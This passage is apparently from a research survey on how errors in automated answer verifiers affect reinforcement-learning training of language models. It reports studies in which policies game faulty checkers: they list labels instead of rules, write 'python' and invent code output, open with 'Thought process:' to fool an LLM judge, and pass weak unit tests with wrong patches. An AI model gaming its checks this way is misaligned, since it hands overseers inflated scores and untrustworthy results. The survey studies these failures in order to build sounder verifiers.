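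The findings apply to commit 49b0713 of Reasoning Gym and commit d8c527f of SynLogic. Sileo and colleagues do not report whether the maintainers have since fixed the defects, so users need to test the version they install.

Simple tests would find some of these faults. Every generator in Reasoning Core has a function that checks, among other things, that the stored answer earns full credit and that unrelated answers don't all pass. The second check would find the fault in `game_of_life_halting`, but the first would miss the one in `intermediate_integration`, because that task's scorer accepts the useless reference answer.

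### Substitution and missing solutions

Suppose a problem asks for all solutions of a² − 2a = 0. The full answer is {0, 2}. A verifier can substitute each value from the response into the equation, or it can solve the equation and compare its solution set with the set in the response.

| Response | Substitution | Comparison of solution sets |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} | Accept | Accept |
| {2} | Accept | Reject |
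| {2, 3} | Reject, since 3² − 2·3 = 3 | Reject |
| No values | Accept, unless the program requires at least one | Reject |

Substitution accepts a = 2 because 2² − 2·2 = 0. The verifier never tests 0 because the response doesn't contain it. An empty response can also pass, since it has no values to fail the check. Python's `all` function, a natural choice for this check, returns True for an empty list.

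The incomplete answer comes from *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026). Yin's mathematics system proposed a = 2 for a problem with the answer {0, 2}, and a substitution check accepted it. Yin then had SymPy solve for the whole set and compared the result with the claimed answer, and this new check rejected it. Yin says the original check lacks completeness, meaning that it can't confirm that the response includes every solution. For an answer verifier, though, accepting a partial answer is a false positive and therefore a failure of soundness.

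Whether it is a mistake depends on what the problem asks for. If any one solution will do, a = 2 is correct, and substitution is the better test because it also accepts a = 0.

Comparing sets requires a reliable solver. Yin therefore wants the designer to declare in advance which problems the verifier covers, for example polynomial equations of degree at most 4 with real coefficients. Anyone can then check, before running the solver, whether the guarantee applies. Testing more points does not give the same guarantee. In a run of 20 problems, Yin's sampling check let three wrong answers through, each because the sample missed the relevant value or gap.

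A generator can sometimes avoid the solver by choosing the solutions first. If it picks 0 and 2 and expands a(a − 2), there are no other solutions, because a polynomial of degree 2 has at most two roots. But starting from a solution doesn't always rule out others. The Sudoku generator starts from a complete grid, and the resulting puzzle can still have more than one solution.

A stored answer can also be incomplete, which causes the opposite error. In SynLogic's `minesweeper` task, a correct answer lists every hidden cell that must contain a mine, but the task's solver uses only one rule. If the number of mines still to be found around a numbered cell equals its number of hidden neighbours, all of those neighbours are mines. Suppose a 1 has hidden neighbours A and B, and a 2 has hidden neighbours A, B and C. Exactly one of A and B is a mine, so C must be the other mine next to the 2. The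 rule doesn't apply to either numbered cell, so the stored answer can omit C, and a verifier that compares responses with that answer will then reject one that correctly includes C.

A checker can work correctly and still be given the wrong thing to check. Yin's verifier passed all 42 of its unit tests, but in the full system a language model divided each problem into parts and told the verifier what to check. In three runs, the system solved between 13 and 16 of 20 problems, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. In some cases, the verifier accurately checked a subproblem that the language model had chosen badly.

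### Lists that pass as rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, study a checker that tests too weak a property. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, labels the trains eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct response is

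`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

which means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. A response can also just repeat the labels:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

A label-only checker tests whether the response assigns the right label to each train. Both responses pass, although the second contains no rule and could not classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues expose such lists by running the same response on a renamed copy of the problem. In the example, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars also get new names but keep their colours. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. They count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. This is metamorphic testing, as in Xin's study, except that here the problem changes and the response stays the same.

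Some shortcuts look like rules. GPT-5 wrote one that called a train eastbound if it had any of several cars listed by name, such as car0_1. Renaming the cars exposes this shortcut too.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 problems at four difficulty levels. The table shows results for the 250 hardest. The last column is the score a label-only checker would give, which counts problems solved with a shortcut as well as those solved with a real rule.

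| Model | Solved on the renamed problem | Shortcuts | Score from a label-only checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, found a real rule for only 3% of these problems, but it would score well above GPT-5 under the weaker checker.

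Shortcuts became more common on harder problems and when GPT-5 mini used more reasoning. But GPT-5 nano produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, so the totals across models mostly reflect its behavior.

Helff and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. No model trained without RLVR produced shortcuts, but two OLMo-3 models trained with it produced none either, and the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Their training experiment is better evidence that a weak checker can cause the behaviour. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with each checker. With the label-only checker, the reward began to exceed the reward under renaming after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The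 experiment covers only one model and one kind of task.

A response can pass the renamed problem without containing the intended rule. For example, it could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths, without using any names. That description would still pass after the renaming but might fail on a new train. Testing the rule on trains that were not in the problem would catch some of these cases.

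### Unit tests

Code is usually checked with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A wrong program passes if it fails only on inputs the tests don't include. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to write patches for real bugs in open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately incorrect patches, and for 14 tasks, or 28.5%, at least one passed the tests. This is the share of tasks with a gap in their tests, so the share of ordinary wrong patches that pass could be much lower. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Among 134 submissions to the benchmark, pass rates were about 14 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the others, after adjusting for difficulty. Rajan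 takes this as evidence that models produce wrong patches that pass in practice. That may be right, but all the submissions faced the same 49 tasks, and the 14 could be easier for some other reason.

Adding tests can make the verifier reject correct programs. Rajan had a language model write new tests for 11 of the tasks and ran each test on the known correct patch. The correct patch failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. One was based on the false assumption that a function called `escape` converts HTML codes into characters, when it does the reverse. A language model judge had approved that test and five similar ones because it assessed what the tests were meant to check without running them. Rajan's repair procedure therefore discards any new test that the correct patch fails. This removes the worst tests, but it checks them against only one correct patch. A remaining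 test could still reject a different patch that fixes the bug equally well, for instance by requiring error-message wording that the task never specified.

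## What verifier errors do to training

During training, every verifier error gives the policy a wrong reward. Random errors are the easiest to analyse, because their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Systematic errors depend on some other feature of the response, such as a keyword or a format, so the policy can learn to cause or avoid them.

### Random errors

Let r be the reward a response deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and write p and n for the false-positive and false-negative rates (ρ₀ and ρ₁ in the first section). If the errors are random, the average rewards of wrong and correct responses fit one formula:

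expected reward = p + (1 − p − n)r.

Because p is the same for every response, it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. This leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − p − n, which is Youden's index from the first section. When J = 0, correct and wrong responses earn the same reward on average, and when J is negative, wrong responses earn more.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which verifier errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that after this division, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. If a share c of the responses is correct, the verifier accepts a share q = p + Jc, and σ = √(q(1 − q)).

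#### One error in a group of eight

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a problem, of which A and B are correct and C to H are wrong. The table shows the advantages that GRPO computes.

| Verdicts | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D to H (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| The verifier accepts C | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| The verifier rejects B | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

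Suppose a policy samples eight responses to a question, of which only A and B are correct, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to the rest. Without errors, the mean reward is 2/8 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A and B each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. If the verifier wrongly accepts C, the update pushes the policy towards C as strongly as towards A and B. If it instead wrongly rejects B, the update pushes the policy weakly away from B and more strongly towards A, which is now the only accepted response.

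If all eight responses in a group are wrong, a single false positive gives the accepted one an advantage of +2.65, when every advantage should be 0. If only one response is correct and the verifier rejects it, every advantage is 0. When correct responses are rare, a false negative therefore usually leaves the group with no training signal, while a false positive reinforces a wrong response.

#### Hard problems

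Suppose 1% of the responses to a hard problem are correct, and the verifier has a false-positive rate p of 1% and a false-negative rate n of 10%. Out of 10,000 responses, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Although J = 1 − p − n is 0.89, only 48% of the accepted responses are correct. Eliminating all false negatives would raise this share to 50%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 90%.

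The advantage gap J/σ shows the same effect, and also its opposite on easy problems.

| Correct responses | Gap without errors | Gap with p = 1% only | Gap with n = 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |

On the hard problem, a 1% false-positive rate harms training far more than a 10% false-negative rate. On the easy problem, the false negatives remove most of the gap, but the policy has little left to learn from it.

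A policy can still learn from the hard problem if the errors are random. Each correct response has a 90% chance of being accepted and each wrong one a 1% chance, so over many groups the updates favour correct answers. This isn't true if the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time.

### Slower learning or lower final accuracy

Rad and colleagues model how the share b of wrong responses to a problem changes during training. With learning rate η, and treating all correct responses as one kind and all wrong ones as another, they get

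db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [b(1 − b)]².

Since η, σ and the squared term are positive, the sign of J determines whether b rises or falls. If J is positive, b falls towards 0 however noisy the verifier is. Random errors would then change only how long training takes. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The results after training are averages of five runs.

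| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results match the predicted directions, with almost no change at J = 0 and a collapse at J = −0.1. They don't show whether the noisy runs would catch up with the clean one, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps.

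At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result that, late in training, the share of wrong responses falls like 1/t² without false negatives but only like 1/t with them. That result, however, favours the run with only false positives, which did worse. The gap J/σ early in training explains the difference better. With 12.8% of responses correct, it is about 1.56 for the run with false negatives and 0.68 for the run with false positives.

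The late-stage result might explain an experiment in which accuracy rose much higher. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on arithmetic with random verifier errors. OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% accuracy without errors, 87.4% with a false-positive rate of 50% and 80.0% with a false-negative rate of 50%. Qwen3-1.7B's losses were small, and false positives reduced its accuracy more than false negatives did. It reached 85.6% without errors, 82.2% with false positives and 84.1% with false negatives.

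Random errors can also permanently lower accuracy if the training method includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. In Rad and colleagues' model, a smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so training settles closer to the untrained policy, and longer training doesn't change this.

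### Choosing the response with the highest score

A verifier's errors can accumulate even without training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. As N grows, the sample is more likely to include a response the verifier scores far too high.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) demonstrates this in a programming language with only six operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. Each of the 60 tasks has a hidden program of four operations, and a candidate program's true reward is the share of eight test inputs on which it gives the right output. The sound verifier runs the candidate. The learned verifier is a linear model, fitted to 1,000 labelled random programs per task, that predicts the reward without running the candidate. It uses the operations the candidate contains, the pairs in which they occur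 and the program's length.

Reddy and Karmakar define soundness as the true reward of the learned verifier's choice divided by that of the sound verifier's choice. This is a relative measure, unlike the yes-or-no property defined earlier.

| Candidates, N | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

At N = 2,048, the program the sound verifier selects has a true reward of 0.831, while the one the learned verifier selects has only 0.104. The learned verifier's predicted score keeps rising with N, but the true reward of its selections peaks near N = 512 and then falls. Its selection at N = 2,048 is still slightly better than a random program, which has a true reward of 0.079, so Reddy and Karmakar go too far in concluding that selection inverts an unsound verifier.

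Independent random errors would not cause such a decline in true reward. Suppose the true quality G and the score P are standardised and jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then G = ρP + an error independent of P, so the highest-scoring of N responses has an expected quality of ρ times its score. With ρ = 0.5, selection achieves half the gain of a perfect verifier, and this gain still grows with N. For the true reward to fall, the verifier's errors must be concentrated among the responses it scores highest.

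The size of the drop depends on the setting. In a larger domain with about 10 billion possible programs, soundness fell from 0.94 to 0.32 at N = 4,096, but the true reward levelled off instead of collapsing. Verifiers used in practice are also much better than a linear model that counts operations, so 0.13 is not an estimate for them.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Training makes the responses that a verifier accepts more common, whereas best-of-N selection can only choose among responses the model already writes. Egashira and colleagues studied this effect with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check without error. They added one faulty rule at a time to this checker and trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four responses per problem. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

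| Faulty rule | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Reject correct responses that contain `\[`, which opens a LaTeX formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept every response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accept every response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training and 53.3% at a lower, less random one, so the 64.3% for "Certainly" is a smaller gain than it first appears. Training with the "python" rule removed most of the model's existing ability. Given 16 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved at least 86% of problems, while the model trained with this rule solved 4%.

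#### Why one word is worse than another

The policy changed how it wrote solutions depending on the rewarded word. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy began with it and then usually worked through the sum correctly. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code for the sum and made up the code's output. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637.

J never became negative during this collapse. The rule adds only false positives, so n is 0 and J = 1 − p can't fall below 0. Rad and colleagues' equation for b doesn't apply here because it treats all wrong responses alike. Their fuller model, which separates different ways of answering, may explain the collapse. In that model, the correct way of answering that is most common at the start replaces the others during GRPO training. If the verifier rewards an invented output as much as a correct sum, the invented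 output can replace the correct ways of answering in the same way.

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how often the trigger, the feature that causes the false positive, appears before training and from its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, calculated from the true rewards. It is positive when those responses are better than average. The researchers trained models with about 60 different three-word triggers, including these four.

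| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Correct sums that use the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Correct sums that use the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeating the prompt |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Correct sums without the phrase |

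The policy can use either of the first two triggers and still solve the problem. But once nearly every response contains the trigger, nearly every response gets a reward of 1, so learning stops and accuracy plateaus.

When the faulty verifier accepted every response containing "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" has a similar conditional advantage but was less common, and accepting it did no harm. Egashira and colleagues explain that the true reward doesn't reinforce such phrases, so they become rarer. That can't be the whole reason, since the faulty verifier still accepts every response with the phrase. Correct responses without the phrase may become common first, after which using the phrase brings no extra reward.

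#### A trigger that works half the time

When the "python" rule accepted a wrong response only 50% of the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training worked almost as well as it did without errors. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the conditional advantage being too low. But the conditional advantage is calculated from the true rewards alone, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty rule applies.

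The expected rewards explain the result better. If the rule always applies, a wrong response with "python" earns 1, the same as a correct response. If the rule applies half the time, that wrong response earns 0.5 on average. Trying to solve the problem then earns more on average once the policy succeeds more than half the time.

At 80%, the trigger should remain attractive until ordinary responses are correct about 80% of the time. In that experiment, Qwen's accuracy first fell as if collapsing, then began to recover after about 100 steps, but ended below the clean run's.

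The effect of verifier errors also depends on the starting model. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python", so the faulty rule had no effect. But tolerance rules that had caused plateaus in the other models made this one collapse, unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%.

#### Avoiding false negatives

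A policy can also learn to avoid a verifier's systematic errors. When the verifier rejected correct responses containing `\[`, both models stopped writing it and lost almost no accuracy. The opposite rule, which rejected correct responses without `\[`, still lowered OLMo's accuracy by about 9 points.

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. Both improved at arithmetic after a delay. If the verifier instead rejects every response to a class of problems, models cannot earn a reward by changing their wording.

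### Training with real verifiers

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors in advance. With a real verifier, the policy has to find any exploitable errors for itself.

#### Judges

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify and used a language model judge for the responses that Math-Verify didn't accept. To estimate the true reward, they had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. With their fine-tuned judge, the training reward followed GPT-4o's grades for about 450 iterations, then rose sharply above them. GPT-4o's grades fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned the two exploits described earlier, a single brace and long strings of meaningless text.

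Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on ordinary responses, but training with it didn't produce a better policy. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged 55.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% with the original judge and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone. These scores are from the best checkpoints, so they don't reflect the later collapse.

The policy didn't exploit the original judge, although in the static test that judge accepted 23.6% of empty or single-symbol answers, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. Chance may also explain the result, since only 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed in Gupta and Joshi's experiment with a different judge, mostly onto empty outputs. When Huang and colleagues used the discriminative judge xVerify-3B, by contrast, the reward stayed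 within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

A much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also failed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where it compared each response with the reference answer. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted. According to Gupta and Joshi, this opening eventually made up 94.26% of the outputs.

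The same model accepted only 1.2% of contentless answers in Huang and colleagues' static test, perhaps partly because their prompt told it to reject nonsense. A judge's robustness score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and input format.

#### False negatives that the policy can't avoid

Xu and colleagues measured how often ordinary false negatives occurred while training two Qwen models on 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. On average, about 20% of all responses were correct ones that the rule-based verifier rejected. By the end of training, the verifier had rejected at least one correct response on about half of the problems.

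False negatives did the most damage early in training. The verifier marked every response wrong for 50% of the problems, but the language models that checked its verdicts did so for only 35%. For the 15% where the results differed, all eight responses received a reward of 0 even though at least one was correct, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. Gupta and Joshi report a final average accuracy of 51.82%, compared with 54.46% when a second verifier recovered some of the false negatives.

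These figures may overstate the usual harm. Xu and colleagues chose problems on which earlier models had a low pass rate. False negatives also lower the pass rate, so this selection probably favoured problems that are hard to verify.

The share of false negatives stayed high throughout training, unlike in the experiment with `\[`. A policy can learn to stop using one LaTeX marker, but many of these rejections depend on how the reference answer is written, which the policy isn't given. For example, the reference for a problem could be "odd" or "any odd number of participants".

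Xu and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that false negatives make the policy change less at each step. They interpret a larger change as better learning. This is reasonable if the rewards are correct, but a policy learning to exploit its verifier also changes a lot.

#### Weak code tests

False positives from real verifiers don't always cause collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose original tests miss many bugs. Training with these tests instead of stricter ones raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two resulting policies differed in accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points.

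The errors were systematic, since a test that misses a bug will miss it every time. But the share of reward given for false positives didn't grow over 800 steps, probably because each gap in the tests lets through a particular mistake on a particular problem, whereas an answer like "python" or "Thought process:" works on every problem. The inflated reward still misleads anyone who uses it to judge progress. The harm may also be smaller because inspection showed that only about half of the supposed false positives were wrong programs.

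### Does the kind of error matter more than the rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. Egashira and colleagues tested this directly by taking the rule that accepts approximate answers and removing half of the accepted range, leaving only values above the correct answer or only values below it. This verifier accepts fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learns from a one-sided range to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

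Structure and rate are harder to separate during training. With the tolerance rule, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. J was then close to 0, so the rate alone explains the plateau. The initial rate was a poor predictor largely because the rate changed. Structure is still needed to explain why "Certainly" left a policy that could solve most of the sums and "python" left one that could solve almost none.

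Random errors can also do serious damage. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments with random flips, a fixed number of training passes and a KL penalty. Those experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test, so some of the loss may come from the training method.

The effect also differs between models. In another cited study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J alone would predict that it learns faster than Qwen (J was 0.4 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen).

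Training can raise scores even when J is 0. Gupta and Joshi report that completely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a rising benchmark score is not enough to show that a verifier's rewards contain useful information.

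The evidence that the structure of verifier errors matters is strongest for false positives that a model can trigger on many problems with one habit. For other errors, the rate can matter more than the structure. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, random false negatives at a rate of 50% lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points, while the systematic rule against `\[` lowered it by only 0.5.

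## Reducing one error without increasing the other

A hybrid verifier applies rules first and consults a language model judge only when the rules reject a response. Because the judge can overturn only rejections, adding it may lower the false-negative rate and may raise the false-positive rate, but it cannot move either rate in the opposite direction.

### Rules first, then a judge

Let p₁ and n₁ be the false-positive and false-negative rates of the rules, and let p₂ and n₂ be the judge's rates on the responses that the rules reject. The hybrid rejects a correct response only if both stages reject it, so

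n = n₁n₂.

It accepts a wrong response if the rules accept it, or if the rules reject it and the judge accepts it, so

p = p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂.

The formulas hold even if the two stages tend to fail on the same responses, because p₂ and n₂ already take the first stage's verdict into account.

Adding a judge with p₂ = 3% and n₂ = 50% to the rules from the first section, which have p₁ = 1% and n₁ = 14%, gives a hybrid with p = 4% and n = 7%. J rises from 0.85 to 0.89. Whether this helps training depends on how hard the problem is. The table gives the results for 10,000 responses. Its last column is J/σ, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses.

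| Correct responses | Verifier | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Precision | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Rules | 5,160 | 40 | 99% | 1.7 |
| 60% | Hybrid | 5,580 | 159 | 97% | 1.8 |
| 1% | Rules | 86 | 99 | 46% | 6.3 |
| 1% | Hybrid | 93 | 393 | 19% | 4.1 |

On the hard problem, the judge recovers 7 correct responses and accepts 294 wrong ones. To keep precision at 46%, it could accept only about 8 of the 9,801 wrong responses it receives, a rate below 0.1%.

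The hybrid is never sounder than its less sound stage, since p is never lower than p₁ or p₂. Strict rules don't block wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the rules reject all answers that merely claim to be correct, but the judge accepts 28.5% of them, the hybrid also accepts 28.5%.

#### Measured gains

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid from Math-Verify and a judge model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On MATH, Math-Verify rejected 4.9% of the correct responses, and the judge rejected 49% of those. The formula gives a recall of 97.6%, matching their measurement. Averaged over their four mathematics datasets, recall rose from 92.9% to 95.7%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.0%. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four, precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4%.

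Training with this hybrid took 25.7% longer than training with Math-Verify alone, and the policy's average benchmark score was 2.3 points higher. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the policy probably got better at mathematics and didn't just learn to write answers the benchmark's verifier could parse.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies with either general-verifier or their own fine-tuned judge as the second stage.

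| Training data | Benchmark | Math-Verify alone | With general-verifier | With the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA Diamond | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

The gain from general-verifier was largest on the general science data, where Math-Verify accepts fewer than half of the correct responses. The fine-tuned judge did more harm than good on two of the three datasets. On GPQA Diamond, the policy trained with this judge ended slightly below the untrained model's 36.4% because it had learned to exploit the judge.

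*TinyV* is also a second-stage judge. Xu and colleagues trained it from a 1.5B Qwen model on 159,000 labelled examples, half of them correct answers, and ran it after a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. It raised average scores by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and added 6% overhead to training.

Most of this gain comes from one of the four benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to verify. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.0 points there and an average of 0.2 on the other three. The training problems were also ones where false negatives had occurred, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a more typical dataset. However, the gain on the other three benchmarks may be understated, because Prime Verifier graded them and may have rejected correct answers in forms that only the TinyV policy had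 learned to use.

A hybrid can also do worse than its rules alone. When Cai and colleagues used TinyV to recheck answers that their rule-based checker had rejected, three of the four models they trained had lower average scores than with the rules alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, averaged 39.3% instead of 41.1%. It's unclear why. Huang and colleagues' hybrid gained 2.3 points on the same training dataset, DeepScaleR, even though most of its answers are easy to verify and leave a judge little to recover. Using a judge without rules was worse for all four of Cai and colleagues' models, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7%.

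#### Why a more accurate judge may not help

A hybrid verifier that uses general-verifier has an overall recall of 98.8%, compared with 95.7% for one that uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. But when each was used to train a policy on DeepScaleR, the policy trained with general-verifier scored 57.0% and the other scored 57.3%.

One reason could be that Huang and colleagues measured recall on answers from a strong 32B model but trained a 7B base model as the policy. Weaker models' correct answers tend to be simpler, so the policy may have produced few of the correct answers that only general-verifier accepts. A policy can also learn to avoid a form that its verifier rejects, so some false negatives disappear during training. Each score comes from a single training run, so a difference of 0.3 points means very little.

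### Making judges harder to fool

Discriminative judges resisted misleading answers in the static tests, and Huang and colleagues found no reward hacking when they used one, xVerify-3B, as the second stage of a hybrid verifier. The policy trained this way reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, slightly above their other policies trained on the same data. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one run, and the last score they report is from step 550, only about 100 steps past the point where another policy had begun to exploit the fine-tuned judge.

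Discriminative judges are also faster. Xu and colleagues tried a version of TinyV that wrote an analysis before giving its verdict and found it too slow to be practical in training.

Developers can also change a judge's training data. For example, they could cut solutions off after the first sentence, label the fragments as wrong and add them to the data. This is meant to teach the judge to reject openings such as "Thought process:", which earned full reward in the collapsed run described earlier. The labels take little work to produce, and they are almost always right because a solution seldom states its answer in the first sentence. But the judge might learn to reject short responses in general, so the data should also include short correct answers.

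Another option is to accept a response only if several judges all accept it. If two judges each accept 10% of wrong responses and their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. If they accept the same wrong responses, the figure stays at 10%. Judges often share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent ones. Each added judge can also reject correct responses that the others accept.

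A strict judge may still work well as a second stage. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which would make it a poor verifier on its own. If it had the same error rates on the responses that the example rules reject, using it after those rules would give n = 14% × 39.2% = 5.5% and p = 3.0%. Both are lower than with the more lenient judge in the first example, because the hybrid applies the judge's false-negative rate only to the correct responses that the rules missed.

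Those AceMath rates, the findings on shared mistakes and most results on how easily judges are fooled come from fixed sets of responses, and such results don't always carry over to training. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model that scores individual reasoning steps withstood a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internals to search for misleading text, but a policy trained against the model still learned to exploit it.

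### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, a developer can leave the verifier alone and adjust its rewards. Let r be the reward a response deserves and r̃ the reward it receives, each 0 or 1. With random errors, the average received reward is p + (1 − p − n)r. Subtracting p and dividing by 1 − p − n gives the backward correction of Cai and colleagues:

r̂ = (r̃ − p)/(1 − p − n).

Its average for a response that deserves r is

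(p + (1 − p − n)r − p)/(1 − p − n) = r,

so the corrected reward is unbiased. Their forward correction needs only n. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by n and the update for a rejected one by n − 1. The table shows both for p = 10% and n = 20%, the rates in their main test with artificial errors.

| | If accepted | If rejected | Average for a correct response | Average for a wrong response |
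|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

Neither method identifies which verdicts are wrong. A correct response that the verifier rejects still gets a negative value, and only the averages are correct. The backward correction also becomes unstable when the verifier is poor. If 1 − p − n is 0.1, an accepted response gets a value 10 higher than a rejected one, so each mistake has a large effect.

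#### What the corrections change

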